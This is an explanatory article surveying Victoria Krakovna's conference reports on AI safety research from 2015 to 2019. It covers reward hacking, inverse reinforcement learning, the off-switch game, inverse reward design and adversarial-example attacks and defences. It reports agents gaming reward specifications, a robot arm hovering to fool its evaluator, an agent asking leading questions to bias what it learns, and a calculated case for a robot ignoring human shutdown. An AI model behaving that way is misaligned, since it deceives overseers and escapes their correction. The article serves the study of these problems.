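# Victoria Krakovna's blog reports on AI safety at machine learning conferences

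## Who wrote these conference reports, and what do they cover?

Victoria Krakovna is a research scientist at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that began in 2014 and works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Between 2015 and 2019 she wrote a series of posts on her blog, Deep Safety, about machine learning conferences she attended, most of them with AI safety research in mind. FLI cross-posted reports to its site, and the NIPS 2016 report also ran on Approximately Correct, a machine learning blog.

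She began the series as a graduate student. In the Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna*, a short profile in her own words, she says she became convinced that AI safety mattered and helped start the institute (FLI) during a doctorate spanning statistics and machine learning. Organising FLI events introduced her to AI researchers and shifted her thesis toward interpretability, the study of how people can understand why a model gives a particular output. She then joined DeepMind's safety team, where she still works. According to *Victoria Krakovna*, a mentor page from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, her current subjects include deceptive alignment (an AI system that only appears to share its designers' aims) and methods of controlling such a system.

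Krakovna helped put on one of the events she reported on, moderated a session at another and co-organised a third. She wanted the field to take safety seriously, and she chose her highlights with that in mind.

### The reports by date

Krakovna's reports are these:

- December 2015: *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015), mostly about new capabilities, with a long passage on a symposium about the effects of machine learning on society.
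- October 2016: *OpenAI Unconference on Machine Learning* (2016), mainly about a discussion session on safety.
- December 2016: *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (2016), a selection of safety papers.
- May 2017: *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017* (2017), on attacks that fool models and defences against them.
- October 2017: *Tokyo AI & Society Symposium* (2017), on a meeting in Japan about ethics, policy and the future of AI.
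- NIPS 2017: a second report on safety research at that conference.
- June 2019: *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019), on a workshop she co-organised.

The Tokyo meeting was not a machine learning conference, and it matters here only for a remark or two. The same is true of Krakovna's slides from January 2017, which summarize researchers' proposals on safety and policy in a line or two each. The Future of Life Institute (2017) put the slides online.

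Krakovna wrote no report on ICML, the third of the big conferences, and only its workshops are relevant here. She seems to have stopped writing conference reports after June 2019. Between September 2018 and April 2024, she posted research summaries, opinion pieces and a personal essay on LessWrong, a web forum with much discussion of AI safety, but no conference reports. She was still posting there on other subjects in 2026. LessWrong is an incomplete record, though, because she did not post the 2019 workshop report there either.

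### Conferences and workshops

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and a paper in the main programme of a leading one carries roughly the weight of a journal article in other sciences. Three conferences are the most prominent. NIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS since 2018), usually meets in December. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, meets in summer. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, meets in spring and is the newest, having started in 2013.

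It is hard to get a paper into the main programme. In 2023, ICLR accepted 1,574 of 4,966 submissions, or 32 percent. According to a lecture from Skoltech, a technical university in Moscow, every paper that year got at least three reviews. An area chair then wrote a "meta-review" that weighed them, a senior area chair confirmed it, and the programme chairs released the decision.

Workshops run alongside the main programme. Each lasts about a day and has one subject, its own organisers and a lighter review, so a new topic can have a workshop before it has many papers that would be accepted to the main programme. CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, co-sponsored a workshop called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild at NIPS 2016, which featured 29 papers. CSER argued that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers somewhere to publish.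 It was describing an event it had sponsored, but workshops do give researchers somewhere to publish. A workshop paper doesn't show that the field at large approved of the work. Krakovna noted that until 2019 ICLR had a single track for workshop papers and no workshops by topic.

### Reward functions and reward hacking

Many of the papers she picked concern reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, often a game or a simulation, and receives a numerical reward set by a rule called the reward function. Over many attempts, the agent shifts toward the behaviour that brings the highest total reward.

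The designer has to hope this total matches what he or she wanted, and often it doesn't. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

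This demonstration, which Krakovna mentioned at the start of her NIPS 2016 report, is an example of reward hacking. The problem later became one of her main subjects, under the name specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies "the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and they had collected around 60 examples by then. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

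Krakovna and colleagues blame the task description, not the learning algorithm, which did what it should. They concede that finding a clever loophole is even a good sign to someone testing algorithms. But a strong algorithm may find a loophole that a weak one would miss, so designers need to specify the reward more carefully as agents improve. Asking people to judge the results only partly helps. In another of their examples, an agent that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that the human evaluator thought it had succeeded.

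### Near-term and long-term safety

Krakovna sorts safety work by the kind of system it is meant for. Near-term safety is about whether today's systems are fair, keep data private and resist attack. Long-term safety is about how to give much more capable AI the right objective and how to keep the ability to stop it.

People in machine learning often told Krakovna that long-term safety concerns distract from immediate ones. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (Krakovna, 2018), she replied by asking what the two could be competing for. Money was the easiest case for her to answer, since donors to long-term work, such as the Open Philanthropy Project and Elon Musk, cared about that work in particular and would probably not have funded work on present systems instead. She thought the long-term field was too small to take much talent from other work.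 She almost completely conceded the point about media attention, because coverage of advanced AI had mostly been alarmist and had put researchers off. She would have been happy for journalists to stop covering superintelligence altogether.

Krakovna gave no figures for any of this, and the point about talent holds only while the field stays tiny. Her positive case seems stronger to the extent that some problems really are shared. She named interpretability and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. A panel she sat on in Tokyo discussed how much of a solution carries over, and she recorded its answer that high-level insights are more likely to transfer than details.

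Problems shared by near-term and long-term safety also make the two harder to separate. The essay first lists interpretability as a present-day concern and later treats it as a problem for both periods. In the NIPS 2016 report, Krakovna put a whole workshop on interpretable models under near-term safety. Any count of "long-term" papers in her reports depends on judgments like these.

### NIPS 2015: capabilities, and one symposium

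The first report contains little safety research. Krakovna attended the conference in Montreal with almost 4,000 other people and was most impressed by the speed of progress. The robotics researcher Sergey Levine began a talk with videos of robots falling over at that summer's DARPA challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency. He then showed his own robots opening a door, screwing the cap on a bottle and hanging up a coat hanger. His method alternated between planning good movements and training a neural network on them.

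A poster by Denton and Chintala presented a pair of networks that produced images in stages, from coarse to fine. One generated the images, and the other was trained to distinguish them from real photographs. People in the experiment mistook the generated images for real ones 40 percent of the time, though Krakovna thought around 80 percent of those on the poster looked realistic. She also described a method of training networks whose result doesn't change when their internal weights are rescaled, and a network with a memory that could answer simple questions about the location and colour of objects.

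Two start-ups, Geometric Intelligence and OpenAI, announced themselves that week. Geometric Intelligence wanted to build systems that learn from less data than deep learning needs. OpenAI was then a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, and it planned to publish its research openly. Krakovna thought this openness was clearly good in the short and medium term, but would be worrying once general AI (a system able to do most of what people can) came close.

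Safety came up at one event, Osborne, Weller and Shanahan's *Algorithms Among Us*. This was a symposium, a longer session on a question of wide interest, and ran from 3 pm to 9 pm on 10 December. FLI co-sponsored it, as Conn (2015) announced in *NIPS Symposium 2015*. Krakovna wrote that she had helped to organise it, and the programme, CSER's *NIPS 2015*, thanks her and her FLI colleague Ariel Conn for help with organising and for designing the webpage.

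FLI had a reason to make the effort. On the panel *Current Issues in AI Safety* (2024), with Adam Gleave, David Krueger, Robert Trager and Gillian Hadfield, Krakovna recalled that safety people and machine learning people were "very separate communities" in FLI's early days, and that it took a lot of work "just to get them to talk to each other". Krueger remembered machine learning researchers of about 2014 as very hostile to the idea. Both were speaking from the safety side, nearly a decade later. Their memories fit the symposium fairly well, except that some of the best-known sceptics came and argued.

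Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, was known for comparing worry about general AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. On a panel in Montreal, he changed Mars to Alpha Centauri. He argued that even superforecasters, the people with the best records at forecasting world events, can't predict events five years ahead, so forecasts over longer periods are useless. Murray Shanahan, who moderated the panel, answered that if nothing can be known beyond five years, nobody can rule out general AI in twenty.

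Shanahan's reply seems right, because Ng needed to be confident that general AI was remote, and his own premise undermined that confidence. The reply doesn't show that general AI was likely or that anyone in 2015 knew what to do about it, and Ng could have argued that nobody did. Instead, he conceded that someone should be doing the work, though it was not his cup of tea.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had a list of what that someone might do:

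- goal-system stability, meaning that a system keeps its objective as it learns and changes;
- interruptibility, meaning that people can stop it;
- containment, or running it where it can do no harm outside;
- turning thought experiments, such as those in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, into formal problems.

Legg called AI safety both overblown and underemphasized. He said the danger was less imminent than newspapers suggested, but the research problems deserved more people and money.

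The panellists also disagreed about interpretability, which was Krakovna's research topic at the time. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, thought its main benefit was robustness. He argued that better transfer learning (reusing on one task what a model has learned on another) should bring the same benefit with no loss of effectiveness. He added that even decision trees, the usual example of a transparent model, aren't always transparent. Percy Liang of Stanford wanted transparency because, he said, the rest of the world needs an explanation of what these systems are doing. LeCun's argument doesn't address this need, since even a perfectly robust model can make decisions that nobody can explain to a person denied a loan. Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft said the field needed a clearer definition of interpretability before drawing conclusions. Krakovna largely agreed with her, and called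 for work on both the definition and ways to make models interpretable without making them less effective.

Krakovna's account leaves out the evening's debate about jobs. Conn (2015) covered the same event in *The AI Wars* and found that jobs were the one worry nearly all the speakers shared. Even Ng, who was relaxed about general AI, called unemployment the biggest challenge.

### The 2016 unconference

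Ten months later OpenAI hosted an "unconference" at its new office, with broad topics and volunteer moderators instead of a fixed programme of talks. Ian Goodfellow, who organised it, gave safety a block alongside subjects such as reinforcement learning. Krakovna moderated the safety block with Nate Soares and Jelena Luketina, and it became an introductory question-and-answer session. Been Kim raised the European Union's new right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, which looked easy to game because nobody had a good way to measure explanations. One possible measure was whether a person could use the explanation to predict the model's next outputs, but that would penalise a system for being cleverer than the person. Goodfellow suspected that making a model resist adversarial examples might reduce its accuracy on ordinary data. The group also discussed whether companies or governments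 were the safer owners of robotics with military uses, but reached no conclusion.

Someone asked how an AI system's objective could represent the values of all humanity. The moderators split this into two problems: getting the system's values into the small region of possible values that humans could live with, and averaging fairly over that region. They said people underestimate the first problem and overestimate the second because they notice how much they differ from one another. The claim about the first problem is persuasive, since the boat in the lagoon was pursuing something that no side in any human dispute wanted. It is harder to accept that people overestimate the second, because who counts, and for how much, is a political question that people have fought over even when their values were close. The group agreed that designers should not lock in the values of the day, to leave room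 for moral progress.

Limits can be written into the objective as a blacklist or a whitelist, but both have drawbacks. A blacklist names what the system must not do, so it fails against any shortcut that its author didn't foresee. Blacklists usually fail in computer security for the same reason. A whitelist permits only what it names, which is safer but also rules out good ideas that nobody has had yet. Krakovna's example was move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, a move that surprised human experts. Krakovna and colleagues returned to move 37 in 2020, placing it at one end of a scale and the flipped Lego block at the other. The designers had expected neither solution, and the researchers had no objective way to tell the good kind from the bad.

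## What safety research did she report from NIPS 2016 and 2017?

Half of the safety papers that Krakovna picked out at NIPS 2016 came from a workshop called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. It was the second of three workshops with that name. The first took place four months before OpenAI's unconference.

### From reliability to alignment

The first workshop took place at ICML in New York on 23 June 2016. Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford organised it with Adrian Weller, Percy Liang, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on long-term safety. Weller had co-organised the 2015 symposium in Montreal, and Liang had spoken there. In the call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone can be confident that a system with a good record will keep performing well on new and possibly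 hostile inputs. His examples were self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants. The workshop's three themes were robustness, adaptation to large changes, and human monitoring.

For the NIPS workshop in Barcelona on 9 December 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley and David Duvenaud of Toronto joined Steinhardt, Weller and Liang. A second *CfP* by Steinhardt (2016) added two themes. "Awareness" meant a system's ability to recognise when it can no longer make reliable predictions. "Value learning" covered how to learn a goal with many competing parts, and how a system should act while unsure what the goal is. Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Weller and Smitha Milli ran the third workshop, at ICML on 11 August 2017. *Final call for Papers for ICML 2017 Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning* (Weller and colleagues, 2017) added questions on reward hacking and on human factors, such as what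 happens to a system's guarantees if its users make mistakes or are hostile. The organisers wanted papers of at most four pages, and reviewers could see who wrote them.

An engineer with no interest in superintelligence could have answered most of these questions, which probably helped to attract papers. The long-term questions were also less prominent in the official programmes. The abstract for *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* on the NeurIPS site lists four of the five themes and leaves out value learning, though the organisers may simply have written it before the call. CSER counted all 29 papers at the Barcelona workshop as AI safety papers, while Krakovna listed three of them as relevant to long-term safety, a narrower category.

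In December 2017, three of the five Barcelona organisers (Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and Duvenaud) returned to NIPS with a workshop under a new name, joined by David Krueger and Anca Dragan. In their description, *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, they observe that people with the wrong incentives are a familiar problem and argue that machines will pose a similar one. The workshop covered three subjects: learning rewards that reflect human preferences, engineering reliable systems, and coping with the limited rationality and information of both machines and their users.

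The August call listed value alignment as one of seven headings, and four months later a whole day was devoted to it. Ian Goodfellow spoke about adversarial examples, Gillian Hadfield about how incomplete contracts relate to alignment, and Satinder Singh about how an agent can ask about side effects. Paul Christiano, Owain Evans and Jan Leike spoke about learning from people's feedback and judgment. The day ended with half an hour of informal discussion of open problems.

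### Six papers from Barcelona

Almost 6,000 people attended NIPS 2016, up from almost 4,000 the year before. DeepMind and OpenAI each released a free collection of environments for training and testing agents, which Krakovna thought would also be useful for testing safety. She listed six papers on long-term safety. Two were in the main programme, three came from the Reliable Machine Learning workshop and one came from a workshop on deep reinforcement learning. Two of the three people she thanked for comments on her draft, Jan Leike and Zachary Lipton, had co-written papers on the list.

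Four of the six papers appear under inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system is given a reward function and learns behaviour that scores well on it. IRL reverses this by using observed behaviour, usually a person's, to infer a reward function that would make that behaviour a good choice. Nobody then has to write the reward function, which is the step that went wrong in the boat race.

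A basic difficulty with IRL, though, is that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, as Amin, Jiang and Singh point out in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). For example, someone who gets up and makes coffee may want the coffee or a break from the person in the next room.

Hadfield-Menell described two further problems with IRL in an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on existential risk from AI. If a robot watches a man wash his face and fetch a coffee, infers his reward function and naively adopts it, the robot will wash its own face and try to drink coffee. Hadfield-Menell considered this a minor flaw and was more concerned that IRL assumes the man behaves as though nobody were watching. People who know a robot is learning from them will often change what they do to be more informative.

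*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan, deals with both problems by treating the situation as a game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and share a reward function, but only the human can see the rewards, so the robot has to infer them from what the human does. Since both players gain when the robot understands the goal, the human has a reason to teach. Krakovna's example was the difference between showing a robot how to make coffee and letting it watch someone make coffee. A person making coffee for herself reaches for the filters without looking, but a person teaching might open the cupboard and point to them.

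Hadfield-Menell told Filan that such games are mainly a tool for analysis, and that building one into a present-day system would not meaningfully reduce existential risk. A system powerful enough to be dangerous would have to track its uncertainty about human goals far better than current methods can. People can also convey only so much about what they want. He said that this last concern was probably part of the motivation for the paper, but not something "you could get through peer review in 2015". If he was right, some safety research entered the main programme with part of its reasoning left out, and anyone who counts papers by their stated aims will miss it.

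The paper by Finn, Yu, Fu, Abbeel and Levine is about scalable oversight, or how to supervise an agent when people can check only a little of what it does. The agent first learns in settings where it receives a reward. A method similar to IRL then treats that experience as an expert's demonstration and infers a reward function from it, which the agent can use in settings where nobody is scoring it. Krakovna called this the first tractable algorithm for semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a reward is available only some of the time. It seems to depend heavily on how well the agent did in the first stage, because the reward function is inferred from that behavior. A month later, in her slides *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, Krakovna (2017) credited Christiano with proposing semi-supervised learning as a way to rely less on people. She also listed Evans for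 a different fix to IRL, which was to account for human actions often being inconsistent and far from optimal.

Armstrong and Leike studied an agent that learns its reward function while trying to earn the reward. Such an agent can have an incentive to bias what it learns. Suppose a cleaning robot can earn 10 points if its owner wants clean floors but only 4 if she wants clean windows, and it has to ask her which she prefers. If both answers are equally likely, asking honestly earns the robot 7 points on average. Asking a leading question that always gets the answer "floors" earns it 10, but an owner who wanted clean windows doesn't get them. Armstrong and Leike discussed ways to weaken this incentive.

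Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell studied the opposite concern, an agent that is too obedient. They used the off-switch game, a variant of cooperative IRL in which a robot can go ahead with a plan or wait for a person to decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot estimates that its plan has a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 10. Going ahead is worth 8 points on average. Waiting for a person who always judges correctly is worth 9, because she stops the bad plans and allows the good ones. If she misjudges one plan in five, waiting is worth only 7, and the robot would do better to ignore her.

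Rewarding a robot for compliance therefore has a downside when people make mistakes. But this calculation relies on the robot's own figure of 90 percent. People want an off switch mostly for when the robot is confident and wrong, and then its estimate of the downside is wrong too.

### Learning without accidents

The other two papers concern safe exploration. An agent that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and some errors are permanent.

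Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause developed SafeMDP, an algorithm that explores an unknown environment without getting into situations it can't reverse. For example, a rover at the bottom of a crater may be undamaged but unable to get out. Before each move, the agent therefore needs evidence that the next place is safe and that there is a safe way back. The algorithm uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that estimate a quantity at an unmeasured point from nearby measurements and give a margin of error. The margin is narrow close to familiar ground, so the agent can extend its safe territory a little at a time. This method relies on neighbouring places being similar, so it may fail at a cliff edge.

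Lipton, Gao, Li, Chen and Deng studied how agents that use deep Q-networks (DQN) forget the catastrophes they have learned to avoid. A DQN is a neural network that learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. Once the agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, examples of it become rare in the agent's experience. The network then forgets them, and the agent eventually repeats the mistake. Lipton and colleagues called this the "Sisyphean curse". Their remedy, "intrinsic fear", trains a separate model to predict how likely each state is to lead to catastrophe within a certain number of steps. This prediction can be used to lower the value of a risky state even when nothing has gone wrong there lately. The model still needs some catastrophes to learn from, so it is better suited to video games than to tasks like surgery, where catastrophes harm people.

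Krakovna thought IRL was promising but complained that most of the papers were about it, and she hoped for more variety at the next NIPS. As examples of other work, she pointed to two papers from UAI, a smaller conference held that summer. *Safely Interruptible Agents* precisely defined what it means to give an agent an incentive to obey a shutdown signal. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* presented a theoretical framework for several agents that learn to predict one another.

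### NIPS 2017 and the lava problem

A year later Krakovna was more upbeat. She thought near-term safety had become mainstream and long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream", according to her report, which MIRI quoted in its newsletter. For long-term safety, she mentioned the Aligned AI workshop and several oral and spotlight presentations, which are talks on selected papers from the main programme. Near-term concerns were more prominent. Kate Crawford gave a keynote on bias in AI, which is online as AI Now Institute's *the trouble with bias*.

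*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), one of that year's oral presentations, addressed the question from the Barcelona call about how to act under uncertainty about the goal. In its example, an engineer named Alice is programming a robot to drive to a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, so her reward function favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. It leaves out lava because she never thought of it, so the robot drives straight through any lava it meets.

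Their proposal is that the robot should treat Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants, and not as the definition of it. They call what she wrote the proxy and what she wants the true reward. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

P(p | w, M) ∝ exp(β × w·φ(p, M))

Here w is the list of true weights, or what each kind of ground is really worth to Alice. The proxy weights are p, and M is the training environment. φ(p, M) is how much of each kind of ground the robot covers, on average, when it follows p in M. The true reward is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by its true weight. β measures Alice's skill. At zero she picks a proxy at random, and at high values she nearly always picks the best one. To turn the right-hand side into a probability, the robot divides it by its total over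 all the proxies she could have written.

For example, suppose the target is worth 10 points and the training map has two routes to it, one over four cells of dirt and one over four cells of grass. Alice can write a proxy that favours dirt or one that favours grass, and β is 1. If her true reward subtracts 1 point per cell of dirt and 2 per cell of grass, the dirt proxy yields a true reward of 6 and the grass proxy yields 2. The formula then gives a 98 percent chance that she writes the dirt proxy. If those penalties are swapped, the chance is 2 percent. A robot that initially considers both preferences equally likely can therefore be 98 percent sure that she prefers dirt if it receives the dirt proxy.

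The true reward could also include a weight for lava of −20, 0 or +20. Neither training route crosses lava, so this weight is multiplied by zero whatever its value. It therefore doesn't change the true reward of each proxy or the chance that Alice writes it. Her choice gives the robot no information about lava, so the robot should consider each of the three weights as likely as it did before.

After training, the robot has to choose between a short route, with two cells of dirt and one of lava, and a long route over six cells of dirt. If Alice does prefer dirt, the totals are:

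| True weight of lava | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| +20 | 28 | 4 |
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| −20 | −12 | 4 |

A robot that takes the proxy literally treats the missing lava weight as zero, expects 8 points and drives into the lava. A robot that is uncertain about the weight but maximises its average score also takes the short route, because that route still averages 8 points if the three weights are equally likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot compare the worst cases. The short route could lose it 12 points, while the long route earns 4 whatever the lava weight is, so the robot takes the long route.

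They tested this in a simulated grid called Lavaland, with no lava in the training maps and 5 percent in the test maps, and measured how often each robot ended up in the lava. The cautious robot did substantially better than the literal one. It also coped with a version of reward hacking in which two sensors agreed during training but not afterwards, by heading for the target that both sensors recognised. In a harder test, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 raw measurements for each cell, and it still avoided the lava. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because it had to find weights that matched behaviour planned on the sorted cells and also work out how uncertain those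 weights were.

The robot's caution can be a mistake, because the unfamiliar cell might have been gold. In the top row of the table, the cautious robot gives up the 28 points it would have earned on the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede this, and expected that the robot would use its uncertainty better by going back to ask the designer. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of things the robot can measure. If the robot recorded only the colour of each cell, probably no set of weights would describe what Alice wants.

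A bigger gap, to my mind, would be the missing Alice.

In the experiments, the researchers wrote the proxies themselves or drew them at random, and no real designer took part. They left it to later studies with people to test whether engineers make the kind of mistakes that the formula assumes.

Companies now commonly train chatbots with a simpler form of learning rewards from people. They ask people to compare answers, fit a reward function to those choices and use it to train the model.

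## What did her two ICLR reports say about attacks, defences and safe machine learning?

Krakovna's report on ICLR 2017 is about the security of machine learning, which she counts as near-term safety. Most of the report covers adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to fool a model. These are usually photographs with changes so faint that people may not notice them. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that models misclassify adversarial images far more often than images with much heavier random noise.

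To compare models, researchers usually limit how much an attack can change each colour value in an image, often to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly no matter how they are changed within that limit. Nobody can try every possible change, so researchers run the strongest attacks they know and count the images the model still classifies correctly. A better attack can later lower this estimate.

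### Attacks on photographs, street scenes and games

Krakovna reported that adversarial images could now fool classifiers in physical form. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered and unaltered pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under normal indoor light, and gave the photographs to an image classifier. In the test with the largest changes, the classifier correctly identified 80 percent of the photographed originals and 36 percent of the altered pictures. Subtler changes often stopped working after printing. One finely tuned kind fooled the classifier on 90 percent of the image files, but once the pictures were printed and photographed, the classifier identified them almost as accurately as the originals.

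She also mentioned attacks on image segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a scene as road, car, person and so on. She was probably referring to *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, in which Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) tried to make people disappear from the network's labelling of street scenes. They removed the "person" label from over 85 percent of the pixels that had it and left over 97 percent of the background labels unchanged. The network relabelled the missing people as whatever surrounded them, so its output still looked like an ordinary street.

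Krakovna found this disturbing because an attacker might stop a self-driving car from recognising pedestrians. Her worry was reasonable, but it combined two results that nobody had yet combined in practice. Kurakin and colleagues had photographed flat prints indoors. Fischer and colleagues had altered image files, and they listed physical-world attacks on segmentation as an open question.

Agents trained to play games were just as easy to fool. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked agents trained on four Atari games with three different algorithms. In many cases a tiny change to what the agent saw cut its score by half or more, and in Pong it could make the agent miss the ball. Agents trained with deep Q-networks were the most vulnerable. Some of these changes were too small for an ordinary image file to record, so an attacker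 would have to alter the network's numerical input directly.

### Does the same mistake carry over to another model?

Attackers often have access only to models similar to the one they want to fool, so it matters whether an image that fools one model also fools another. Krakovna reported the encouraging finding that if an altered picture of a school bus makes one model label it "crocodile", another model will give it the same label at most 4 percent of the time.

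The figure comes from *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, in which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested 100 photographs on five networks. But it covers only attacks that aim at a particular wrong answer. Any wrong answer can be dangerous, for example if a car mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post. When any wrong answer counted, between 61 and 95 percent of the images made for one network also fooled another. The changes to those images were fairly large, and fainter changes carried over poorly.

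The good news was partly out of date, because the same paper introduced a method whose chosen wrong answers did carry over to other networks. Krakovna added that it seemed to work well only if the attacker had access to a model similar to the target. The results fit her reading. When the attacker had two networks from a family of three, the chosen answer carried over to the third 38 to 46 percent of the time. For the two networks without a close relative, the rates were 24 and 11 percent.

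Liu and colleagues also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model and training data they knew nothing about. Of the images made with the new method, 76 percent received labels unrelated to the real subject, and 18 percent received labels close to the one the researchers had chosen. The researchers judged the labels by eye, so both figures are rough.

### Three defences

Two of the defences that Krakovna described try to detect altered images without changing the classifier. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small network to a classifier and trained it to distinguish altered images from genuine ones. On a standard set of small photographs, its accuracy against the most damaging attacks was over 90 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It also detected attacks it had not trained on, if they were similar to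 or weaker than the training attack.

These tests used equal numbers of altered and genuine images, which makes a detector look more reliable than it would be when altered images are rare. If 10 images in 10,000 are altered, a detector that is right 90 percent of the time about either kind will catch 9 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

Metzen and colleagues found a more serious weakness themselves. The detector's accuracy could fall to about the level of guessing when an attacker knew about it and tried to fool both it and the classifier. They retrained the detector against such attackers, which brought its accuracy back above 70 percent.

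The other detector relies on principal components, which are patterns that add up to any image, ranked by how much the strength of each one varies across real images. The early patterns capture broad areas of light and dark, while the late ones capture fine detail that hardly varies between ordinary photographs. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that adversarial images look normal in the early components but vary far more than normal in the late ones. When comparing an altered image with a clean one, their detector rated the altered image more suspicious at least 92 percent of the time on all three image sets tested. They warned that future attacks might get past it completely.

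Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. The developer makes altered images throughout training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, did this with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that was far larger than the sets used for this before. They tested the result with a simple attack like the ones in training, and with a stronger one that the model had not trained on:

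| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78% | 78% |
| Simple attack | 27–31% | 74–75% |
| Stronger attack | 1–23% | 2–29% |

The ranges cover different sizes of change. The training almost closed the gap for the simple attack but did very little against the stronger one. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on the stronger attack but saw no benefit.

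One of their models scored higher on altered images than on clean ones. The attack used the correct label to choose the changes, and the model had learned to infer the label from them. This is close to reward hacking, since the model scored well on the robustness test without becoming robust.

Krakovna also noted their finding that larger models resisted attack better. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), released a month after her report, supports this. In its experiments, small networks trained against a strong attacker learned nothing useful, and performance improved with network size.

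### Was defence catching up?

Krakovna's overall impression was that attacks were still ahead of defences, "but the defense side is starting to catch up". Within a month, Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) bypassed all ten detection methods it tested, including the two she had described. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) still described progress on defence as slow, and found that most proposed defences were soon shown to have been tested incorrectly or incompletely.

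She was closer to right about adversarial training and larger models. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) compared 18 networks on the same kind of small photographs that Metzen and colleagues had used. An ordinary network classified about 95 percent of unaltered images correctly but had a robust accuracy of zero, while one from 2023 had a robust accuracy of 71 percent. That is a big improvement, but it took six years, and even on small pictures in ten categories the network still fails more than a quarter of the time after changes that don't fool people.

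Salvatore and colleagues suggest a reason. They estimated how many independent directions there are in which the images a network classifies as cats with high confidence can vary. Real photographs of cats vary in about 10 directions, while the images the ordinary network classifies as cats vary in about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Nearly all of these "cats" look like static to a person, and they fill so much of the space of possible images that any picture of a dog has one close by. More robust networks have smaller sets of such images, but even for the best network the images vary in about 250 directions. The evidence is a correlation and a simplified mathematical model, so it doesn't prove that the size of the set causes the weakness.

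Much of the field has since moved on to language models. In *Position*, presented at ICML 2026, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call even the old problem of small changes to images "largely unsolved" and argue that the newer problems with language models are harder to define, solve and measure. Researchers agree on what counts as a mistake by an image classifier and how much an attacker may change the image, but someone attacking a chatbot may type anything, and there is no formal definition of the harmful answers the developer wants to prevent. People still find the worst failures by hand more reliably than programs do, so developers can't rely on automatic searches. Companies also change their models without notice, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

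Nicholas Carlini, who broke the ten detectors, is one of the paper's four authors, and people whose work is breaking defences may well be pessimistic about them. The paper also presents the opposing case, that newer models are harder to attack than older ones and that layers of safeguards around a model protect users. Rando and colleagues accept that the average attack may now fail more often, but say the worst case has barely improved. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly describes current language models as vulnerable to "especially egregious" failures under attack. Its suggestions include adversarial training on a larger scale, so one of the three defences from 2017 is still in use.

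### The Safe ML workshop of 2019

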